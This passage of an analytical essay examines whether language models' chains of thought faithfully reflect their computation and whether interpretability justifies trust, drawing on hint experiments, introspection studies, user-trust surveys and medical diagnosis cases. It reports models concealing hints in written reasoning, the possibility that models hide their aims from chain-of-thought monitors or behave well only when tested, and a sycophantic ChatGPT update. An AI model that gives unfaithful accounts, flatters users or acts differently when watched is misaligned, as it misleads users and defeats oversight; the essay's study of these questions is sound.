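These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In a separate paper, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 chains of thought and got rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. A difference of a few points between two models in different studies is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

There is also some disagreement about whether a chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that it isn't necessarily. The hint might prompt a model to reconsider one option, and the written steps might then really lead to the answer. Such an account would still be incomplete by the standard of Barez and colleagues, but much more informative than Claude's claim about a calculator. Conversely, a model that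 mentions the hint may still invent the rest of its reasoning.

Asking models to be open about hints isn't a reliable solution. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), a study of 11 models, found that instructing models to report any hints led them to report hints that weren't there, with a false-positive rate of 68.2 per cent.

### An almanac and a sealed calculator

Hallucinated reasoning may result from the gap between a model's output and its computation. A model computes its answers in activations that the reader doesn't see, and training scores the text it writes without comparing that text with the activations. The model can therefore learn to write convincing reasoning that has little to do with how it gets its answers.

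Two imaginary machines can help test this argument. The first has a glass case, so anyone can watch it work. It answers questions by looking them up in a printed almanac, which wrongly lists Houston as the capital of Texas. When asked for the capital of Texas, the machine answers "Houston" and adds that it found the answer on page 212. The account is faithful and the machine is completely transparent, but the answer is false.

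The second machine is a calculator that someone has welded shut. Nobody knows how it works, but it never makes a mistake.

Opacity and false answers can therefore each occur in a machine without the other. When a language model gives a false answer, the cause is something other than opacity, such as a fact it never learned, an incentive to guess or a link it skipped.

Opacity makes false answers harder to find. If one entry in a hundred in the almanac is wrong, a reader can compare the almanac with an atlas and learn in advance which questions the machine will get wrong. If a fault in the calculator affects one sum in a hundred, its owner can't find those sums by looking inside, and has to check the answers one at a time by some other method. Opacity may also allow mistakes to last longer, since it's hard to repair a fault that nobody can find.

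The same is true of a machine's account of how it works. Suppose the calculator prints "added the ones, carried the 1" under each sum. The owner couldn't tell whether this described its workings or whether the manufacturer had set it to print the same words every time. If the almanac machine printed a false account, people could see through the glass that it was doing something else.

The argument is therefore right about unfaithful accounts, which by definition don't match the model's computation and are hard to detect because that computation is opaque. But it doesn't explain false steps, because written reasoning can match the computation and still be wrong. For example, a model may write 17 × 6 = 92 because it computed 92, when the correct answer is 102.

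### People also invent reasons

Some people think it's unfair to expect faithful accounts from models when humans don't give them either. The classic evidence about humans comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were actually identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. The models in the study by Turpin and colleagues were also influenced by position and gave other reasons.

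Barez and colleagues still think models should meet a higher standard than people. In important matters, we can often check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but people often accept a chain of thought without checking it. Training can also teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to leave its real aims out of its written reasoning. And researchers can examine a model's activations, while it would usually be wrong to inspect a person's private thoughts.

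The comparison is a good reason not to treat unfaithful accounts as a defect that only machines have, but it doesn't make those accounts more believable. Nisbett and Wilson ran an experiment to find out what had influenced the shoppers, rather than relying on their explanations, much as researchers now use hints to test models.

### When a model needs its written reasoning

A better defence of chains of thought is that a model sometimes can't reach its answer without one. If a task takes more steps than the layers can carry out for a single token, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, which makes the text part of the computation.

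One way to test for this is to cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer immediately. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did this after each sentence of the reasoning. If a model gives the same answer with half its reasoning as with all of it, it had probably settled on that answer before writing the second half. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so much of the written reasoning plays no part in reaching it.

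In some hint tests, researchers can also predict the outcome before the model starts reasoning. For *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used a model's activations to predict whether it would use a hint. The predictions they made before the model had written a word were as good as those of a second model that read the entire chain of thought.

Dhoot and colleagues tested whether models are more open about using a hint when they need to write out their reasoning to use it. Some hints stated a wrong answer, while others gave a calculation that the model had to complete to find it. With the calculation hints, most models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint only slightly more often than they would have chosen that answer by chance. For GPT-5.5, the gap between those two rates was 5 percentage points, down from 38 when the hint stated the answer. Claude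 Opus 4.8 still followed many of the calculation hints, but nearly always said so.

This is encouraging for anyone who monitors chains of thought for misbehaviour that requires complicated planning, but it doesn't quite prove that the models had to be open. Some may have been unable to complete the calculation, or less willing to follow a hint once they had to reason about it explicitly. Models also differ in which tasks they need written reasoning for. Most of the eleven needed it to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did. As models improve, they may be able to do more without writing anything down.

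Models also often mentioned hints they could have followed silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect this is a habit from post-training, in which case different training could remove it.

Even when a chain of thought improves the answer, its content may not be the reason. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after training with meaningless filler such as rows of dots, apparently because the extra tokens let them do more computation. We therefore need to test whether changing a written step changes the answer, and can't assume the step matters just because the task is hard.

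### What models can report about themselves

Models that could observe their own activations could give more faithful accounts of their reasoning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested Claude models for this ability by inserting concepts into their activations. To get a pattern for "all caps", for instance, Lindsey recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a comparison text. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

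Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It wrote this before producing any text that could have revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used a suitable layer and strength. Newer models may do better, since the most capable ones in the study generally did best.

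Lindsey counts a model's description of itself as introspection only if it is true and depends on the internal state it describes, so that it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating something from training. A description also doesn't count if the model worked it out by reading its own earlier output. Claude's account of carrying the 1 isn't introspection by this definition because it's inaccurate.

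In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. When asked, Claude said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also added the concept of bread to Claude's earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its activations, although the intention here was not its own.

These abilities still fall far short of a faithful account of reasoning. Noticing that a concept is active is much simpler than knowing which of many parallel steps led to an answer, and even the best models usually failed to notice. When they succeeded, they often added details. Opus 4.1 described the "all caps" pattern as overly intense and said that it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could confirm that the model had detected and correctly identified the pattern, but the rest of the description may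 have been invented.

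## The argument that explaining models would justify trusting them

Models can't yet describe their own reasoning reliably, so faithful explanations have to come mainly from researchers who study the models' computation. Many of these researchers hope that explanations will help people decide when to trust a model. Lindsey and colleagues write that, in medicine, interpretability "could increase (or decrease, if appropriate!) trust" in a model's outputs. The possible decrease is important because an explanation that made doctors trust every answer more would also make them trust the wrong ones more.

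### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, Lee and See define trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a machine expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a patient with no doctor nearby may follow a chatbot's advice without trusting it.

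Trustworthiness is a property of the model, not an attitude of the user. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines it in relation to a "contract", such as giving correct diagnoses or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract, so it can be trustworthy for one and not for another. A person trusts the model if they believe it will keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. Trust therefore requires something to be at risk, so asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task reveals very little.

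Trust in a model is warranted when it rests on the model's reliability at the task in question. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for this by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model worse, and measuring their trust again. If someone trusts a model because it has an elegant interface, they will still trust it after its accuracy falls. Such trust is unwarranted even if the model always performs well.

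The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which keeps the danger of disappointment small, from well-grounded trust, which removes it. Explanations of language models could probably support only justified trust, since they usually leave something out and the output also depends on a random draw.

### More trust and better trust

Lee and See describe failures caused by too much trust in automation and by too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

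The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes the same point about people and institutions. In her public talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls more trust "a stupid aim" and says she would prefer more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted someone untrustworthy. In an interview for the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, she adds that matching trust to trustworthiness is a matter of judgement.

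Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and three people decide which answers to accept.

| Person | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half at random | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Accepts selectively | 75 | 72 | 3 |

If the first person became as trusting as the second, they would accept twice as many right answers and twice as many wrong ones. The third person rejects 8 right answers but also 17 of the 20 wrong ones.

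Lee and See define calibration as how well a person's trust matches a system's capabilities, and resolution as how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If 80 of 100 answers are right, someone who gives each answer an 80 per cent chance of being right is well calibrated, but their trust has no resolution. A published accuracy figure can improve calibration, so explanations would be more useful if they improved resolution by helping people tell which answers are wrong.

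### The argument and its supporters

Supporters rarely set out the whole argument, but it needs something like five premises:

1. Anyone who relies on a model for something serious needs grounds for expecting it to succeed in the case at hand.
2. Test results alone don't provide such grounds for new cases.
3. A correct account of the model's computation would provide them.
4. Researchers can obtain such accounts.
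5. People who receive these accounts will trust the model more where it is right and less where it is wrong.

If all five are true, explaining models would lead to warranted trust.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is one of the best-known supporters of this argument. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argues that many businesses don't use AI for high-stakes financial or safety-critical work because they can't fully limit its behaviour, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He thinks better interpretability would help them limit the possible errors. His long-term aim is a kind of brain scan that would reveal a model's weaknesses and any tendency to deceive. This version of the argument is mostly about developers, so it depends less on how ordinary users respond to explanations.

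The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* claims more cautiously that safe and trustworthy systems could become easier to build as people understand them better. Some supporters have a financial interest in the argument. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, particularly in industries that value explanations.

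The fourth and fifth premises are factual, so researchers have to settle them by testing explanation tools and observing how people use explanations. The first three depend more on what counts as a good reason to rely on something.

### Grounds for relying on an answer

The first premise is plausible for a surgeon but much too demanding for someone who wants a chatbot to suggest a film. People need stronger grounds for trusting a model when a mistake would do more harm. The rule for guessing on a test applies here too, so if a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, relying on the model is worthwhile only when it is more than 99 per cent likely to be right.

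Suppose a model answers 98 per cent of questions correctly, which is below that threshold. Its accuracy is 99.5 per cent on a common kind of question, which makes up 80 per cent of the total, and 92 per cent on a rarer kind, which makes up the rest. A user who can tell the two kinds apart can rely on the model for the common kind, while a user who knows only the average shouldn't rely on it at all.

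So the premise is right that an overall average may not be enough to justify trust. But finding better grounds doesn't require looking inside the model. In this example, a developer could test the two kinds of question separately.

### What tests leave out

Jacovi and colleagues compare trusting a model because of its test results to trusting a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Someone who trusts a model for this reason is trusting the tests, so the test cases must be accurate and resemble the cases the model will face, the world must not change much afterwards, and a good score must mean that the model can do what the user wants.

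Even under these conditions, rare failures are hard to rule out. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, we would need about 30,000 cases without a mistake. In either test, we would learn little about a kind of case missing from the sample.

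Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire blames this on how little the tests revealed about what was changing inside the model. Yet users noticed the problem by reading what ChatGPT wrote, so a better test of its behaviour might have caught it. The case shows that OpenAI's tests were inadequate, but not that catching the problem required looking inside the model.

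Deception is a better example. Amodei says that testing a model for deception by observing its behaviour is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The behaviour may be informative, but a deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

The second premise is therefore too strong for cases that closely resemble those tested, where a good record can be enough. It is more convincing for unfamiliar cases and for models that might hide something. In such cases, explanations could show whether the method that succeeded in the tests would also work elsewhere. In the Dallas example, they could show whether a model had memorised the sentence or worked out the state.

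### Whether a correct account is enough

Jacovi and colleagues think an explanation gives people grounds for trust only if they understand how the model really reached its answer and that method matches what they already consider good reasoning. For example, a small decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. If it makes a complicated medical decision, a person with no medical training can follow every branch and still not know whether the questions are the right ones.

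Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, draw a related distinction between explaining a judgement, which means showing why someone reached it, and justifying it, which means showing why it is a good one. We can fully explain why the machine in the glass case answered "Houston", because it looked up the capital of Texas in a faulty almanac, but there is no good justification for that answer.

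Sometimes we can't tell whether a method is faulty until we know what people will use it for. In a well-known medical example, a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as lower risk than others. This matched the data, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The model would be useful for predicting deaths under existing care, but dangerous for deciding which patients to send home. An explanation could reveal the rule about asthma, but someone would need to know how hospitals work to see the danger.

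Supporters can reply that explaining a faulty system is still valuable because it gives people a reason to distrust it. Jacovi and colleagues call this warranted distrust and count it among the aims of explanation. They also describe a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, but is right more often about some groups of people than others. An explanation that revealed this pattern would make the model useful without changing its accuracy.

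An explanation can often justify distrust more easily than trust, because one bad step can be enough to make an answer suspect, while finding a good step doesn't show that the others are good or that researchers have found them all. The third premise is true only if the explanation is reasonably complete, covers how the model will behave in the new case, and reaches someone who knows the subject well enough to judge the method.

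### A diagnosis the prompt didn't mention

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced a medical answer, an example that helps show what a doctor might gain from an explanation. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and blood tests showed slightly raised liver enzymes. The researchers asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about.

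Claude suggested visual disturbances, and its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features that normally respond to discussions of it were active. The pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure features, while the other findings contributed less. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active too, which suggests that Claude was also representing an alternative diagnosis.

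To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features. The features for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia switched off, and Claude became most likely to suggest asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders. The internal diagnosis had therefore affected which question Claude proposed.

The doctor could probably learn the diagnosis without the trace, because the case is a textbook one and Claude went on to write that the symptoms strongly suggested pre-eclampsia. But written reasoning can be invented, and the trace would give the doctor evidence that this part was faithful. It would also show that a gallbladder disorder was the main alternative and that the pregnancy had counted for more than the liver results. If the liver results seemed especially important in this patient, the doctor would have a reason to look again.

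The doctor couldn't tell from any of this whether the woman had pre-eclampsia. A urine test would be much better evidence. The doctor also couldn't learn from the trace how often Claude is right about such patients, or whether it had overlooked a third possibility.

Another of the researchers' cases is less clear-cut, which might make it more useful to a doctor. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. It explained in detail that chest pain would point to a more urgent heart condition. The trace of Claude's computation showed features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the heart's blood supply. But the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, or whether the urgency had influenced its answer. A doctor who knew this would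 have some reason to treat the written explanation cautiously, even though the question was sensible.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their example doesn't show that interpretability tools are good enough for anyone to trust a model's medical answers without an expert. They also found that Claude seemed to use many rules of thumb at once, some more medically sound than others.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

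A common objection is that people already rely on medical treatments that nobody fully understands. Hatherley and colleagues discuss a version by the philosopher Alex John London. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that ill people care more about whether a treatment works than how. He calls preferring a simpler, less accurate model "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings benefits that offset its lower accuracy.

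Explanations have also misled doctors, and in medicine a good trial is often more reliable than an explanation. Surgeons once removed far more tissue than necessary from many women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

One reply is that these treatments passed trials that measured what happened to patients, whereas tests of a diagnostic model usually measure how often it names the right disease. Hatherley and colleagues point out that an accurate diagnosis helps only if doctors and patients respond to it well. Doctors who distrust an opaque system may ignore it even when it is right.

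Suppose that doctors alone diagnose 60 out of 100 patients correctly. An opaque system would get 90 right, but the doctors follow it for only half of their patients, chosen without regard to whether it is right, so they make 45 + 30 = 75 correct diagnoses. A simpler system would get 85 right, and the doctors follow it for 90 patients, chosen the same way. They then make 76.5 + 6 = 82.5 correct diagnoses, more than with the more accurate system. Lee and See suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be the better choice if people can rely on it more appropriately.

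This reply depends on how doctors behave, so it can't show in advance that explanations are worth a loss of accuracy. Public opinion doesn't clearly favour explanations either. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanations above accuracy in healthcare than in other areas.

London's objection is also weaker against explaining an existing language model than against replacing it with a simpler one, because researchers can trace a finished model without making it less accurate. But Hatherley and colleagues note that explanations produced this way are approximations, that they often leave out important information, and that an explanation written for an engineer may be useless to a doctor.

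### MAI-DxO as a hard case

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) poses a difficulty for the view that people need an explanation of a system before relying on it for serious decisions. It works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests before it gives a diagnosis. Several simulated doctors propose, debate and check diagnoses, while the system weighs the cost of each test against its likely value.

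Microsoft published its latest results in *Science* in October 2026. The main figures are in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), an article from the Korean news site iNews24.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors without references | Doctors with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very difficult published cases | 83% | 22% | 36% |

On a separate set of emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and doctors 47 per cent.

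If these figures carried over to real patients, the system would correctly diagnose 47 more of every 100 difficult cases than a doctor with textbooks and an internet search. Withholding the system until researchers could explain its computation would be hard to justify to those 47 patients.

The debate between the simulated doctors is readable, but it doesn't provide that explanation, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Much of the accuracy seems to come from the underlying language models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which describes an earlier version, reports that OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6 per cent on its own, at an estimated cost of $7,850. With the debate, MAI-DxO reached 79.9 per cent for $2,397, or 85.5 per cent for $7,184.

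There are good reasons not to trust the system with patients yet. The comparison was with generalist doctors, but specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation didn't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

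These reservations support London's position more than the argument for explanations, because a comparison with specialists and a successful trial would answer them without anyone explaining a diagnosis. The system would still get 17 per cent of difficult cases wrong. A trial can estimate how often this happens, but it may not show whether the next patient's diagnosis is wrong. An explanation might show this if doctors could use it to recognise a mistake.

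### Answers that can be checked

Sometimes people can check a model's answer instead of having to trust it. If a model says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. This is quick even though finding the factors may have been difficult, and it works whether the model calculated them, remembered them or guessed.

The same approach works for much harder mathematics. AI systems now solve major open problems, often writing their proofs in a language called Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if one fails. Mathematicians who accept the result rely on that program rather than on the model that found the proof. The check gives them very good reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't explain why the model tried one approach before another.

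Someone still has to check that the statement in Lean matches what the mathematicians meant. If a mistake in a definition makes the problem easier, the program may correctly confirm a proof of the wrong theorem. Checking the statement is usually a much smaller task than understanding the model, and it doesn't require access to the model.

People can sometimes check a model's answer directly, without tests or explanations of the model, and this weakens the argument. But direct checking works only when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, and a programmer can at least partly check code by running it. A doctor who has to choose a treatment tonight may have no quick way to confirm a diagnosis. Explanations are therefore most valuable for trust where the stakes are high, the cases are unfamiliar and nobody can check the answer in time.

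### Repair, appeal and discovery

People may also want explanations for reasons unrelated to trust. An engineer repairing a model needs to know what went wrong even if everyone already distrusts it. Amodei compares this to a doctor who uses a scan to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug and then scans the patient again to see whether it is working.

Scientists may want to learn from a model. Amodei notes that AI has become much better at predicting patterns in DNA and proteins, but people often find these patterns hard to understand. A biologist who tested each prediction in a laboratory would not need to trust the model, but might still want to understand the patterns.

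A person who wants to contest a loan refusal needs a faithful explanation of it. If a bank cites the applicant's income when the deciding factor was their postcode, the applicant will appeal on the wrong grounds. Amodei says the law already keeps opaque models out of some uses, such as mortgage assessments, because lenders have to be able to explain their decisions.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many of those used for hiring and credit scoring. The right applies when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of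 the main elements of the decision.

This is much less than an account of the model's computation, such as an attribution graph. A bank might be able to comply by explaining that an employee had used a model's score for the application, and which facts about the applicant had mattered most. But if the bank doesn't know which facts affected the score, it may struggle to give even this explanation accurately.

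The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for this right. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it may be of little use to people before then.

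## How people judge answers, with and without explanations

The fifth premise is that explanations will make people trust a model more where it is right and less where it is wrong. Researchers can test this prediction by counting how many right and wrong answers people accept with and without an explanation. But people have expectations of a model even before they see an explanation, and these expectations are often mistaken.

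### Guessing what else a model can do

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people try it on a few and guess how it would do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses with a survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tests on subjects such as law, literature and mathematics.

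For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict when people would change it. According to its predictions, a wrong answer changes people's expectations more often than a right one. If a model fails an easy question, people tend to expect it to fail a harder one, but if it gets the easy question right, they learn little about the harder one.

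Someone who sees a student solve one problem can reasonably expect the student to solve a similar one, but this inference is less reliable for a language model. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which positions some football players ended up in after a series of swaps, but failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. Seeing the correct answer had made people more confident that the model would solve the other puzzle.

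Such mistakes can make a more capable model worse in practice. Suppose a weak model can do only arithmetic, while a strong model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The strong model would do at least as well on any test. But a user might realize that the weak model can do only arithmetic, ask it only arithmetic questions, and get no wrong answers. If the same user saw the strong model solve a multivariable problem and gave it all three kinds of question in equal numbers, a third of its answers would be wrong.

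To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's performance. If b is a person's estimate of the chance that an answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for one question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

The number α sets how much wrong answers count, and therefore how confident someone should be before relying on the model, as with guessing on a test. The threshold is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and scaled them to lie between 0 and 1. These are the results for three of the eight models they tested.

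| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 per cent threshold and the worst at 99 per cent, but the differences at 99 per cent are tiny. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 per cent chance of getting those questions right, with GPT-4 only one or two percentage points higher. These expectations also came from BERT imitating the participants, not from the participants directly. The calculus example shows that a better model can be worse to rely on, but the survey is weak evidence that this was true of GPT-4.

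Models have improved much since then, but their performance is still uneven. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

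Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four questions in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. The test also exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built it around questions that at least one model had already got wrong and chose failures that would look absurd. Still, recent models have reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a programming contest, and a user who knew that would be unlikely to check whether they could count mugs. Failures in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a user who mainly gives models text would see far fewer errors.

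### Judging an answer on the screen

People also misjudge answers they can see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and the model's usual explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants couldn't see the probability the model had given its answer.

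People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent right and PaLM 2 only 50 per cent. People used to a chatbot that is usually right would have had no reason to expect such low scores.

People's poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to excuse. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models' computation therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but people couldn't get it from the explanations.

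In a second experiment, people were more confident in GPT-3.5's answers when the explanations were longer, but no better at telling which answers were right. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in the right answer 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with the briefest responses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

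### One answer, five presentations

A chain of thought gives people much more to judge than an ordinary explanation does. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people make good use of it. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow much of an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

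The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
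|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 47% |
| Chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 42% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 44% |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |

In the earlier example of 100 answers, the selective person accepted 90 per cent of the right answers and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. None of these groups was nearly as selective. People who saw only the answers did worst, accepting wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

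Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". They conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that people accept more answers, right or wrong. But false trust was highest when people had no explanation.

The conclusion doesn't fit the chain-of-thought results. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, whereas a merely persuasive explanation would have raised both. The one-sided argument raised both, but by 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones. Taken at face value, the figures show that every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

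The chain of thought and the two-sided arguments produced the same gap of 21 points, but people who saw the two-sided arguments were more reluctant to accept any answer. They rejected about 7 more of every 100 right answers, and about 7 more of every 100 wrong ones, than people who saw the chain of thought.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the model is and how harmful its mistakes are. In the experiment, half the answers were wrong, and the extra caution made people reject about as many additional right answers as wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, then out of every 100 answers they would reject about 6.6 more right ones and 0.7 more wrong ones. The extra caution would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as accepting a right one did good.

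### How certain the results are

Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so all of these differences could be considerably larger or smaller than they look.

Palod and colleagues compared the group that saw arguments on both sides with each of the other four groups. Two differences in how people judged the answers were statistically significant before correcting for the number of comparisons. People who saw only the answers made fewer correct judgements (p = 0.032, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 3 times in 100 if there were no real effect), and people who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). But the researchers made 12 such comparisons, enough for a low p-value to easily turn up by chance, and neither difference is significant after a standard correction.

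The researchers didn't compare the chain of thought or the one-sided argument with the answer alone, although the claim that explanations create false trust depends on that comparison. The share of right answers that people accepted rose by 15 points with the chain of thought, which is a little over twice the standard error if we treat every judgement as independent. Each person made several judgements, so the evidence is probably weaker than that. The experiment is only modest evidence that chains of thought help people recognise right answers, and it is not good evidence that they make people accept more wrong ones.

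### Explanations that feel helpful

After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 per cent of the chains of thought, a difference much too large to be chance. V3 wrote the one-sided arguments without being asked to describe R1's reasoning, so any match with that reasoning was a coincidence. Participants' feeling that they understood the model therefore did not reliably indicate whether the explanation came from it.

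Palod and colleagues also mention an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as faithful ones. This is a problem for the fifth premise, because if people can't tell the two apart, they will trust a model just as readily when its explanation is invented.

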